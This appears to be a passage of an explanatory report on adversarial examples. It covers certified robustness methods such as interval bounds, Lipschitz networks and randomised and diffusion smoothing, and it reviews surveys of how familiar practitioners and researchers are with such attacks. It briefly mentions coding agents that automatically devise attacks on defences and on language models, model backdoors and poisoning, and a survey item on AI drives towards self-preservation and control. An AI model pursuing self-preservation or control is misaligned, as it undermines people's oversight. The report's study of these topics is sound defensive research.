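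Nobody seems to have published scores for 2026 models. The team's public collection of logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes nothing newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Coding agents have improved so much since then that the 2025 scores are a poor guide to what one could do now. Crosley (2026), in *AI Agent Research*, describes a March 2026 paper on a related task, in which Claude Code, running in a loop, devised attacks on language models that beat the published ones. A better search method helps with that task, but most of the failures in AutoAdvExBench came earlier, while the agent was still trying to run old research code and get a gradient from it.

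## Defences with a mathematical guarantee

A defence that has only survived attacks can always fall to a better one. A certified defence comes with a proof instead. Along with its label for an input x, it gives a radius r and a certificate that

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r.

If a model labels a picture "panda" with a certified L2 radius of 0.5, every picture within 0.5 of it also gets the label "panda". This guarantee holds against any attack within that distance, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

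The certificate guarantees that the label stays the same, but the label may be wrong. A model that mistakes a panda for a gibbon can have a certificate for "gibbon", and a program that labels every picture "panda" would have a certificate of unlimited radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures whose labels are both correct and certified at radius r. A certificate also covers only changes up to the stated size, measured in the stated norm. In the earlier example, moving a thin white stroke sideways by one pixel was an L2 change of 6.3, far outside a radius of 0.5.

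Attacks give an upper limit on a model's robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower limit. If a model has a certified accuracy of 50% and the best attack reduces its accuracy to 60%, its robust accuracy is between 50% and 60%. For each picture in the remaining tenth, either a stronger attack would fool the model or a better proof would certify its answer.

### Exact verification

An exact method takes a network, a picture and a radius, and determines whether an adversarial example exists within that radius of the picture. Once the solver has fixed which units of a ReLU network output zero, the network is linear and easy to check. But if 30 of the units could be either zero or positive depending on the perturbation, there are more than a billion combinations. Solvers can rule out many of them together, but in the worst case they have to check every one.

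Exhaustive search can find adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) ran projected gradient descent on a handwritten 8 for 200 steps with ten restarts, at an L∞ budget of 0.1, and the network still classified it as an 8. An exhaustive search found a change of the same size that made the network classify it as a 2.

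In the main tests, the researchers gave a commercial solver ten minutes per picture. If it ran out of time, they tried a rougher calculation, and if that failed too, they counted the picture as attackable. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) says that nobody had made exact methods work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (unit outputs). Even at that size, the methods worked only on networks whose training limited what they could learn.

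### Bounds passed from layer to layer

Conservative methods are faster because they don't have to certify every picture that is safe. The simplest is interval bound propagation, which works out the lowest and highest values each unit could take, one layer at a time.

Suppose a picture has two pixels, a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, and the attacker may change each by 0.1. Then a lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and b between 0.3 and 0.5. The first layer has two units:

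u = a + b and v = a − b.

The exact range of u is from 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 to 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, and the exact range of v is from 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Neither can be negative, so a ReLU leaves both unchanged.

The next layer computes the score s = u − v, and the network outputs "eight" if s is above 0.5. Going by the ranges alone, s could be as low as 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the method gives no certificate. But u − v equals 2b, which is never below 0.6, so the answer can't change. The method can't detect this because it keeps only the range of each unit. The lowest u requires a to be 0.5 and the highest v requires a to be 0.7, so the two can't occur together.

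The calculated range for s is 0.8 wide, twice the true width of 0.4. The calculation for the next layer starts from this overly wide range and can include more impossible combinations, so the bounds loosen with depth. If the ratio of calculated to true width doubled every two layers, the bounds for a 20-layer network would be about 1,000 times too wide.

Gowal and colleagues got good results from this crude method by training networks to suit it. Part of their training loss uses the worst case, in which the correct label's score is at the bottom of its range and every other label's score is at the top of its own. They started with a perturbation budget of zero and raised it slowly, and the networks learned weights that kept the ranges narrow. Computing the bounds takes only about as much computation as two forward passes.

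On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, they reached a certified accuracy of 32%, compared with 22% for the previous best method. Mądry's adversarially trained network is still 44% accurate at this budget under the best known attack, but that accuracy isn't guaranteed against other attacks. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, certified accuracy rose from 81% to 92%. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, certified accuracy was only 6% at a budget of 1/255.

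Another conservative method uses the Lipschitz constant K, a limit on how much a network can stretch a change to its input. If the input moves by an L2 distance d, the output moves by at most K·d. For a classifier that chooses between two labels by the sign of a score f(x), the certified radius is |f(x)|/K. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid K for the whole network, but it is usually far too large, because a layer may barely stretch a change that the previous layer stretched fully. For example, ten layers with a constant of 2 give a K of 1,024.

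*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building the network from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. These matrices, combined with other operations that never enlarge a change in their input, keep the whole network's constant at 1. This let the team train networks with up to two billion parameters, while most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million.

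### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter took a different approach, which works with a base network f of any size and design. They don't certify f itself. They use it to build a new classifier g, which returns the label that f gives most often when random noise is added to the picture:

g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + η) = c) is largest.

Here η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, added to every value. The noise is much larger than the attacks it protects against, so a picture and a slightly altered copy produce nearly the same collection of noisy versions, and the vote hardly changes. Lécuyer and colleagues proposed the method earlier, with a looser guarantee.

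Let p_A be the probability of the most common label, A, and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g keeps its label under any L2 change smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a share of a bell curve into standard deviations. With only two labels, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The proof for that case goes like this:

1. The noisy versions of x form a cloud centred on x. A change δ moves the centre to x + δ, and g still answers A if f gives that label to more than half of the moved cloud.
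2. All that is known about f is that it gives the label A to a share p_A of the original cloud. The proof therefore has to allow for the worst possible arrangement of the two labels.
3. By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, the worst arrangement is a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with the other label on the side that the cloud moves towards.
4. For that side to hold only a share 1 − p_A of the original cloud, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from x. The vote is tied when the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary, so any shorter δ leaves A with a majority.

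Nobody can prove a larger radius without knowing more about f, because for every longer δ, some base classifier with the same probabilities makes g change its label.

Suppose σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, the square root of which is 388. If the change is spread evenly, the guarantee covers 0.64/388 = 0.00165 per value, or about 0.4 of one grey level out of 255, which is too small for an ordinary 8-bit file to record. The guarantee also covers more concentrated changes, such as altering 100 values by 16 levels each. But an L∞ budget of 8/255 on a picture of this size allows an L2 change of 12.2, which is 19 times the certified radius.

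Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and his co-authors estimate it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the picture and take the most common label as A.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get the label A.
3. From the count, calculate a lower limit for p_A that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the limit is above one half, return A and the radius, using 1 − p_A for p_B. Otherwise abstain.

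If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the label A, the lower limit is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63 instead of 0.64. The number of copies also caps the certified radius, which can't exceed about 3.8σ even if all 100,000 get the same label.

Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware. Predicting a label without certifying a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier then abstained on 12% of ordinary pictures. Even with a change slightly smaller than R, an attacker can also make the classifier abstain by bringing the vote close to a tie.

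The base network has to recognise noisy pictures, so Cohen and his co-authors trained it on them. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. On ImageNet, noise with σ = 0.25 gave 67% accuracy on clean pictures and 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. With σ = 1, clean accuracy fell to 44%, and certified accuracy was 12% at radius 3.

### Smoothing with image generators

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) removed the need to retrain the classifier by putting a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of it. The proof still holds because the denoiser and classifier together count as f. But the denoiser needed special training, and certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 was only 33%.

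Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, proved to be much better denoisers. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier, without training either further, and certified 71.1% of ImageNet pictures at radius 0.5. They used a single denoising step. The usual series of steps gives sharper pictures but adds details that weren't in the original, and the classifier then makes more mistakes.

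In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) train one network to represent a clean picture and its noisy versions in the same way, so the network needs no separate denoiser. Their largest model certifies an ImageNet picture in 1 minute 41 seconds. In their tests, the 2022 method took 3 minutes 52 seconds, even with a tenth as many noisy copies.

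The table gives certified accuracy under the L2 norm. The researchers trained or ran their systems at several noise levels, so the figures in a row don't all come from one classifier.

| Method | ImageNet, r = 0.5 | ImageNet, r = 1 | ImageNet, r = 2 | CIFAR-10, r = 0.25 | CIFAR-10, r = 0.5 | CIFAR-10, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 61% | 43% | 22% |
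| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 (fine-tuned for CIFAR-10) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 79.3% | 65.5% | 35.5% |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 73.4% | 61.4% | 39.2% |

Lei and his co-authors report beating the 2022 method at every radius on ImageNet, but the original 2022 figures are higher than theirs at radii of 0.5 and 1. Their comparison uses a rerun of the older method with a smaller classifier, matched in size to one of their own models. The rerun scored 61.0% at radius 0.5, compared with 71.1% originally. The smaller classifier gets 81% of clean ImageNet pictures right and the one used in 2022 gets 89%, so a good part of the original score comes from having a better classifier. The clearer gains since 2022 are in speed and at large radii. However, these ImageNet tests used only 500 or 1,000 pictures, so a gap of two or three points could be chance.

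*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) avoids having to choose one noise level for all pictures. One network picks the noise level σ for each picture, and another classifies the picture with that amount of noise. The choice of σ needs its own certificate, since an attacker could otherwise change the label by changing the noise level. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two chances of error add up. The team also checked its proofs with Lean, a proof-checking program.

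On ImageNet, this single system certifies 60.6% of pictures at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2. The 2022 method with σ fixed at 0.5 certifies 64.4% and 0% at the same radii. On CIFAR-10, the new system takes about 23 seconds per picture, compared with 14 for standard smoothing.

Other recent work addresses the denoiser's errors and the computation that sampling requires. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, point out that a diffusion model's estimate of the noise is slightly wrong, so the classifier receives pictures unlike those it was trained on. They train the classifier on the noise it handles worst, and report record results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, keep the step-by-step denoising, adapt it to each picture, and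 prove a guarantee for the whole process. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying pictures almost ten times faster by calculating the effect of the noise on a linear approximation of the network.

Hu and colleagues object that smoothing is too slow and that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too much for security-critical uses. Their own certificates are deterministic but cover fewer pictures. On ImageNet at radius 1, their two-billion-parameter network certifies the right label for 22.4% of pictures, up from 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network but less than half of what smoothing achieves. On CIFAR-10, with extra synthetic training pictures, a smaller version reaches 81.7% at radius 0.14 and 55.8% at radius 0.42. Their objection about speed seems stronger than the one about false certificates, because a 0.1% chance of error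 matters little when smoothing fails to certify the right label for more than a quarter of ImageNet pictures at radius 0.5.

### Is it a guarantee against the right threat?

Few real attackers have to keep their changes tiny, and this objection to norm-bounded research applies to certificates too. Serban and colleagues consider the choice of distance an open question. One alternative they mention, the Wasserstein distance, measures how much brightness has to move across a picture and how far, so a one-pixel shift counts as small. But an L2 certificate can't simply be converted into a useful one for shifts or stickers.

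A guarantee weakens even when it is converted from one common norm to another. On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 0.5 covers changing every value by only about 2.3/255, while the standard L∞ budget is 8/255. A larger radius is also not always better, as the certified MNIST model showed by rarely agreeing with people about altered digits.

Cohen and his co-authors say the motive for work on certified defences is that only a proof can end the cycle of defences that look strong until somebody breaks them. If their proof and code are correct, no later attack can push their classifier's robust accuracy at radius 0.5 significantly below 49%, so readers do not have to wonder how hard they tried to break it.

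The objection about relevance and the reply about reliability are both right. A certificate is better evidence that a classifier can be stable under small changes than any number of failed attacks. It is much less useful to a company whose attackers can crop, rotate or replace the picture. Even attackers who need to hide their changes can go far beyond the certified sizes. The attacks on commercial chatbots allowed each value to change by up to 16/255, which on a 224 × 224 picture can add up to an L2 change of 24, twelve times the largest radius in the table.

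## How familiar practitioners in industry are with adversarial examples

Being familiar with adversarial examples can mean having once seen the altered panda, or being able to derive the attack that produced it. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning*, used a scale that separates such levels. They interviewed 15 people who work on machine-learning products at small European companies, then asked them how well they had known several attacks before the study. There were four possible answers:

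- "Never heard": the person did not know of the concept before the study.
- "Heard of": the person had heard of it and could put it into context if necessary.
- "Dabbled in": the person could explain it in a five-minute talk.
- "Familiar": the person knew it and could write down the mathematics.

For adversarial examples, the top level of familiarity means being able to write something like "maximise J(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε" and explain the symbols. A five-minute talk needs no formula, but the speaker must know that the attacker uses the model's behaviour to work out how to change the input. An engineer who remembers only that stickers on a stop sign can fool a computer has heard of the idea but could not give the talk.

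*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) sets a much lower bar for familiarity than the interviews. In its online survey, 83 practitioners could say that they were not familiar with an attack, were familiar with it but had no defence in place, or had implemented a defence. Somebody who could give a talk on adversarial examples but not write the formula would count as familiar in this survey but not in the interviews. The two studies may therefore be consistent even if one finds that one person in 14 is familiar with adversarial examples and the other finds that more than half are.

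### What the question gives away

Suppose an engineer at a bank knows that some applicants adjust small details on a loan form until the model approves them, but has never heard the terms "evasion attack" or "adversarial example". If asked only about the terms, she would say she didn't know them, but she would recognise the problem at once if someone described it.

Boenisch and colleagues wanted to count practitioners who know an attack but not its name, so they put a short explanation next to each name. The explanation of evasion describes a minimal change that alters the model's prediction, and gives adversarial examples as an instance. Everyone who reads it knows roughly what an adversarial example is before answering, and some may tick "familiar" because the idea sounds plausible.

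Bieringer and colleagues' rating form listed the attack only by name, as "evasion / adversarial examples". But the interviewers had already shown each participant a description of evasion, with the example of a dog picture that a classifier takes for a cat, and had asked whether the attack mattered for the participant's project. They collected the ratings after the interview so that the list of attacks would not influence what participants said in it. Participants therefore had to recall what they had known about the concept before the interviewers explained it.

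To check whether participants were overstating what they knew, the team added two obscure terms to the form, "neural trojans" and adversarial initialisation, in which an attacker tampers with a network's starting weights so that training goes badly. Hardly anyone claimed to know either, so participants were evidently not ticking everything. But a neural trojan is nearly the same as a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model, and most participants had heard of "poisoning / backdooring". They may well have known the attack only by the second name.

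An open question doesn't suggest an answer to the participant. In the last part of each interview, before describing any attacks, the team asked about security problems in the participant's own project. Five of the 15 participants mentioned no attack specific to machine learning until the interviewers brought the subject up. Boenisch and colleagues also used open questions, in a pilot with 32 students and 41 people reached through AI companies. Evasion was one of the four attacks they identified from the answers, so some people could describe it unprompted, but the paper doesn't report how many.

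### How many have heard of them

The most widely quoted figure comes from the main survey by Boenisch and colleagues, which ran from July to October 2020. About 20 of the 83 respondents, or 24%, ticked "not familiar" for all four attacks on the list. Besides evasion and poisoning, the list had inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to extract information about its training data, and impersonation, in which an attacker imitates someone's data record, for example to gain access. Boenisch and colleagues write that these respondents had "never heard" of any of the attacks, but some may have recognised a name without being familiar with the attack.

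The paper shows familiarity with evasion alone only as a bar in a chart. Its text reports that more than half of the respondents had at least heard of the attacks, and that familiarity did not differ significantly between the four. Since 24% knew none of the attacks, at most 76% knew of evasion. So somewhere between 42 and 63 people said they knew of evasion after reading a description of it.

The paper's questionnaire also asked respondents whether they had implemented solutions to prevent an attack, and 10% to 20% said they had. The paper describes these respondents as having "implemented an attack", for example to test a defence, but their answers don't show whether they had ever made an adversarial example.

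The survey also asked about eight software libraries for security and privacy, including CleverHans, Foolbox, AdverTorch and ART, which provide ready-made attacks for testing models. About half of the respondents knew TensorFlow Privacy, which serves a different purpose. Fewer knew the other libraries, and very few had used any of them. An engineer who had tried an attack in 2020 would probably have come across at least one of the four attack libraries named above, so for many respondents "familiar" probably meant that they had read about evasion rather than tried an attack.

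The interview results are consistent with the survey. Bieringer and colleagues report that most of the 14 people who returned the form had heard of the common attacks, including evasion. The paper shows the exact counts only in a chart.

### How many could explain or use them

Of those 14 people, only one claimed to be able to write down the mathematics of any attack, in this case evasion. Yet nine of the 14 had doctorates, and the group averaged 6.6 correct answers on a quiz of eight multiple-choice questions about machine learning, where guessing would have given about 2.7. One question was about which loss is used to train deep networks. The fast gradient sign method needs little more than that loss and its gradient, so many of them could probably have learned the formula in an afternoon.

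The result may slightly understate what the group knew. The one participant who did not return the form worked in cybersecurity, spoke of "standard" attacks on machine learning, and said that his company designed its system with them in mind, so he might have been the second person at the highest level of familiarity.

Participants' descriptions of their own knowledge were also a poor guide to what they knew. One participant who reported having taken a course in adversarial machine learning thought that poisoning might apply only to neural networks, although attackers can poison many other kinds of model. Another reported no background in security or adversarial machine learning, yet correctly explained that somebody could steal a model by sending it 100,000 images, collecting the answers and training another model on them. Bieringer and colleagues found no strong relation between education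 and knowledge of attacks in their small sample.

Many participants mixed up attacks on the model with ordinary computer security. When considering evasion, one objected that an attacker would have to know how and where the company deploys its software and "which keys we use". Keys protect a system against break-ins, but an attacker can submit an altered picture the way any customer would, without a key. Another participant took "backdoor" to mean malicious code in a Python module, although on the form it meant a trigger that a network learns from poisoned data.

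Participants often mentioned model theft and code theft together, as if they were one problem, but they did not pair evasion with any particular ordinary security threat. They were also far more certain about ordinary security than about attacks on models. Everyone who mentioned a defence named at least one ordinary measure, such as passwords or encryption, while only eight of the 15 mentioned anything that makes the model itself harder to attack. Several of those eight had introduced the measure for another reason. For example, retraining a model was meant to improve its accuracy.

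A Microsoft team found similar gaps at larger organisations. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations (at some, one person did both jobs). Only five organisations said they had working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. The paper doesn't define "working knowledge", and adversarial machine learning covers poisoning, model theft and other attacks as well as adversarial examples, so these answers can't be placed exactly on the four-step scale. Working knowledge presumably means more than having heard of the subject.

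Many security analysts in the same interviews mistakenly expected the algorithms in TensorFlow, PyTorch and Keras, the standard software for building networks, to be secure against adversarial manipulation already, because large companies had released them. That expectation is reasonable for ordinary bugs, but even a bug-free library will train a fragile network, because the weakness comes from what the network learns. Someone who expects the library's makers to have fixed the problem may have heard of adversarial examples but could not yet give the five-minute talk.

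### Worry is a poor measure of knowledge

Siva Kumar and colleagues also took each organisation through a list of attacks and asked which one would affect it most. Adversarial examples came near the bottom:

| Attack | Organisations that chose it |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model theft | 6 |
| Model inversion | 4 |
| Backdoors | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |
| Adversarial examples in the physical world | 0 |

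Each organisation could choose only one attack, yet the answers add up to 29, as does the paper's table of organisation types. The tables of organisation size and of how organisations build their systems add up to 28. Perhaps one organisation fell under two types and gave two answers, but the paper does not explain the difference. One extra answer would not change the order of poisoning and adversarial examples.

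More than two organisations may have known about adversarial examples. The interviewers had just gone through the list with them, and an organisation that understood the attack well might still have feared poisoning more. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning stood out because of Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post offensive messages. They also point out that none of the organisations made cars or drones, where physical attacks would matter most.

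The paper gives two figures for how many organisations lacked the right tools to secure their systems, 25 of 28 in its introduction and 22 of 25 in its findings. Three government organisations did not answer the question satisfactorily, so the larger figure seems to count them as lacking tools. Neither figure measures familiarity with adversarial examples, because an organisation can know what they are and still have no tool for dealing with them.

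### Who knows more

Boenisch and colleagues combined the answers to their survey into an awareness score, assuming that people who know about one attack or defence tend to know about others. They used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding one hidden quantity behind a set of answers. The score draws on 13 items, such as access control, encryption methods and the four attacks. Evasion is only one of the 13. They left out adversarial training because the answers about it were too weakly related to the rest.

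The score runs from 0 for the respondent who knew least to 1 for the one who knew most. The median was 0.39, and the middle half of the sample scored between 0.17 and 0.52. Boenisch and her co-authors describe this as relatively low awareness, but the scores only compare respondents with each other, so they can't show how much the respondents knew overall. If all 83 had been leading experts, one of them would still have scored 0, and the median could still have been 0.39.

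Before they were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the scores ran from −1.55 to 2.21. Factor scores average zero by construction, and zero becomes 1.55/3.76, or 0.41, on the new scale. A median of 0.39 therefore shows only that the typical respondent was close to the group's average. The 24% who knew none of the attacks are better evidence of low awareness, because whether someone knew an attack was not measured relative to the other respondents.

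The score is more useful for comparing respondents with each other. It rose with years of experience in machine learning. The correlation was 0.36, so experience accounts for roughly 13% of the differences in rank. People who design their own networks or write machine-learning tools, about half the sample, also scored higher than the rest.

Education made no detectable difference, possibly because respondents' education varied too little to show one. Of the 83 respondents, 80 had a degree, and for 55 of them a master's was the highest. The result also fits with how respondents said they had learned about the subject, since 73% named practice and 67% self-study, but only 30% named university courses.

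The team also found no significant difference between companies of different sizes, although the result was close to significant (p = 0.054) before they corrected for the number of tests. With 83 people spread over nine size categories, they could easily have missed a real difference.

The awareness score correlated least with how important respondents said it was to secure their models. About 65% called it important or very important, but the correlation was only 0.07. Boenisch and her co-authors suspect that some respondents gave the answer they thought was expected, because the introduction had told them the survey was about security.

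### Who took part

| Study | Who answered | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | 28 organisations, 18 of them large | Working knowledge of adversarial machine learning | 5 of 28 |
| Boenisch and colleagues | 83 practitioners, many of them also in research | Knew of evasion, after reading a definition | Between half and 76% |
| Boenisch and colleagues | The same 83 | Knew none of four attacks | 24% |
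| Bieringer and colleagues | 15 people at companies with fewer than 200 employees | Mentioned an attack on machine learning unprompted | 10 of 15 |
| Bieringer and colleagues | 14 of the same 15 | Could write down the mathematics of evasion | 1 of 14 |

These samples are small, and none was random. Even if they had been random, the one in 14 would be compatible with a true share of about 1% to 32%, the five in 28 with 8% to 36%, and the 24% with 16% to 34%.

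Boenisch and colleagues advertised their survey on LinkedIn, Reddit and their institutions' own channels. Of the 1,471 people who followed the link, 94 completed the questionnaire, and 83 remained after the students were removed. They offered no payment, to keep out people who would click through the questions for the money, and accepted that people already interested in security might be overrepresented. People who found the questions confusing may also have been more likely to give up. Both effects would make the sample better informed than practitioners in general.

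The survey is also only partly about industry. Respondents could name several fields in which they used machine learning, and 48 of the 83 named academic research, while 38 named industry and 39 named industrial research. Most worked in Europe, and 59% had only one to three years of experience. In a much larger survey by Kaggle, a website for data scientists, 55% had less than three years, so the sample was not unusually junior.

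The two interview studies sampled opposite ends of the range of companies. Siva Kumar and colleagues left out start-ups and chose organisations with fairly mature machine-learning work, mostly from fields such as cybersecurity, health care and government. Bieringer and colleagues approached two multinationals with more than 140,000 employees each, but both refused after internal risk assessments. The researchers then turned to smaller companies, found mainly through lists of promising start-ups. Organisations in security-sensitive fields and employees with doctorates should know more about attacks than most, so if anything, these samples too probably overstate familiarity.

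Bieringer and colleagues interviewed the start-up employees at about the same time as the 2020 survey. They held all the interviews remotely because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and their paper first appeared in 2021.

### Since the spread of chatbots

All of these figures therefore predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and more recent surveys have not replaced them. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) still relies on the 24% from 2020 to describe how little practitioners know about attacks. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) and a study by Mink, Acar and colleagues (2023) mainly examine which attacks practitioners take seriously and what keeps them from defending against attacks.

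The largest recent survey is the *AI Cyber Security Survey Report*, commissioned by the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In January and February 2024, interviewers telephoned 350 businesses that were using AI or considering it. The stated aims were to find out what kinds of AI the businesses used, how they protected it and what they planned to do, but not whether they had heard of particular attacks.

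Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, did ask about particular attacks, but they asked only 12 professionals. They recruited some through posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and the rest through their university's alumni network. Eight participants with experience of neural networks chose the attack they thought best described what somebody might do to such a network. Five chose poisoning, two chose changing the input to force a wrong prediction, and one chose reverse engineering.

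This result resembles the ranking from 2020 and has the same drawback, because people who chose poisoning may also have known about adversarial examples. The survey had no scale of familiarity, and it can't show whether familiarity has risen or fallen. Some of its percentages are also impossible for 12 people. For example, it reports that about 95% had worked with machine-learning algorithms, but 11 of 12 is 92% and 12 of 12 is 100%.

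Familiarity with adversarial examples may have risen or fallen since Boenisch and colleagues surveyed practitioners. They thought that knowledge might improve as more students took courses in machine learning, and their more experienced respondents did know more. But anyone with one to three years of experience today entered the field after chatbots had become common. Many of these newcomers build products on another company's language model and may never train a classifier or compute a gradient. They have probably heard of jailbreaks and prompt injection, but no one has yet surveyed a large group of them to find out whether they have also heard of adversarial examples.

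## What is known about academic researchers

Nobody seems to have published a survey or interview study of whether machine-learning researchers know what an adversarial example is. Any answer has to draw on studies of other groups, surveys of researchers about other subjects, and counts of papers.

*Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) surveyed people about adversarial attacks but deliberately excluded those who only do research, because it is about the threat to industry. Most participants were engineers who develop or test algorithms. All of them claimed to be familiar or partially familiar with adversarial attacks, which surprised the research team. That is a much higher share than other studies of practitioners found, though "partially familiar" may mean little more than having heard of the attacks.

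Kakkad and colleagues set out to compare industry and academia, but their academic participants were 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University, only one of them a doctoral candidate. They recruited the students with posters for "security or CTF enthusiasts" (CTF, or capture the flag, is a kind of security puzzle contest). Ten specialised in information security and two in artificial intelligence. The students tried two puzzles, one of which involved poisoning a bakery chatbot's training data. One of the 15 said that earlier contests had taught them something about adversarial machine learning, while nine had learned about attacks on websites. These answers give some indication of what the contests teach, but very little of how familiar academic researchers are with adversarial examples.

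Boenisch and colleagues found similar awareness scores for academic and industrial respondents in their 2020 survey, but many respondents belonged to both groups, and the score covered much more than evasion.

### A survey about AI safety

The largest closely related survey is reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021). In September and October 2019 they emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Respondents rated their familiarity with AI safety research on a slider from 0 (might be hearing of the concept for the first time) to 4 (might have worked on it). On this scale, 3% were "not familiar at all" and 15% were "very familiar".

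Before answering, respondents read that AI safety research makes AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. The three examples given were making algorithms interpretable to humans, ensuring that a system's behaviour matches its operator's true intentions, and ensuring that a system is robust to "distributional shifts or adversarial inputs". A distributional shift is a change in the kind of data a model receives, with or without an attacker, so adversarial inputs are half of the third example.

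The 15% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share who had worked on adversarial examples. A researcher who builds tools for interpreting networks could truthfully choose 4 without ever having read a paper on attacks. Another who wrote a thesis on adversarial training might choose 1 because she considers it computer vision and associates "AI safety" with runaway superintelligence. The 3% can't be converted into a share unfamiliar with adversarial examples either, because someone who had never heard of AI safety might know all about them, and many of the other 97% may have known only about interpretability.

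Answers about AI safety may also depend on how a survey defines it. A similar survey in 2016 gave different examples of AI safety, including formal verification and long-term existential risks, and did not mention adversarial inputs. In that survey, 47% of respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, compared with 68% in 2019. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the new definition may explain part of the difference.

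They also looked up a random sample of 446 people who had not responded and compared them with those who had. Respondents were more likely to be doctoral students (33% against 20%) and to work in academia (80% against 68%), and their work had been cited less. The survey is therefore a reasonable source on junior academics, but its questions were about a different subject.

### Knowing a term and knowing the idea

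Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured familiarity with individual terms, but "adversarial examples" was not among them. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded, about two thirds of them academics. Respondents rated how well they knew eight terms on a five-step scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Four of the terms came from reviews of AI safety and four from machine-learning courses at Stanford University.

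The table shows the share of people who chose one of the two lowest steps, meaning they had at most heard of the term.

| Term | Meaning | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | What humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed, as a goal for AI | 77% | 80% |
| Instrumental convergence | AI systems with different goals would pursue common sub-goals, such as self-preservation | 63% | 70% |
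| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems that become more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the parameters with the lowest average loss on the training data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | Statistical models in which each variable depends directly on its neighbours | 41% | 44% |
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values reliably | 33% | 30% |
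| Logistic regression | A simple linear classifier | 2% | 0% |
| Machine learning algorithms | The basic methods of the field | 0% | 0% |

The surprising row is empirical risk minimisation, because it is the principle behind most model training:

minimise over θ (1/n) · Σ J(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ).

Here n is the number of training examples, and the sum adds up their losses. Adversarial training keeps this formula but replaces each loss with the worst loss an attacker can cause within the budget. People who train networks routinely minimise an average loss, yet 43% of Field's respondents had either never heard the term for this or had only heard of it.

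The logistic regression row shows that many of these people knew an instance of the idea. Programs usually fit a logistic regression by minimising its average loss, and only 2% of respondents had at most heard of logistic regression. So at least 41% knew something about a standard case of empirical risk minimisation but had at most heard of the general term. They may not have been able to write down the formula, since someone who answered "know a little" about logistic regression may only have called a function in a software library.

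The results for instrumental convergence were similar. Although 63% had at most heard of the term, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% accepted something close to the idea without really knowing the term. However, agreeing with a survey statement is weak evidence that someone understands the argument behind it.

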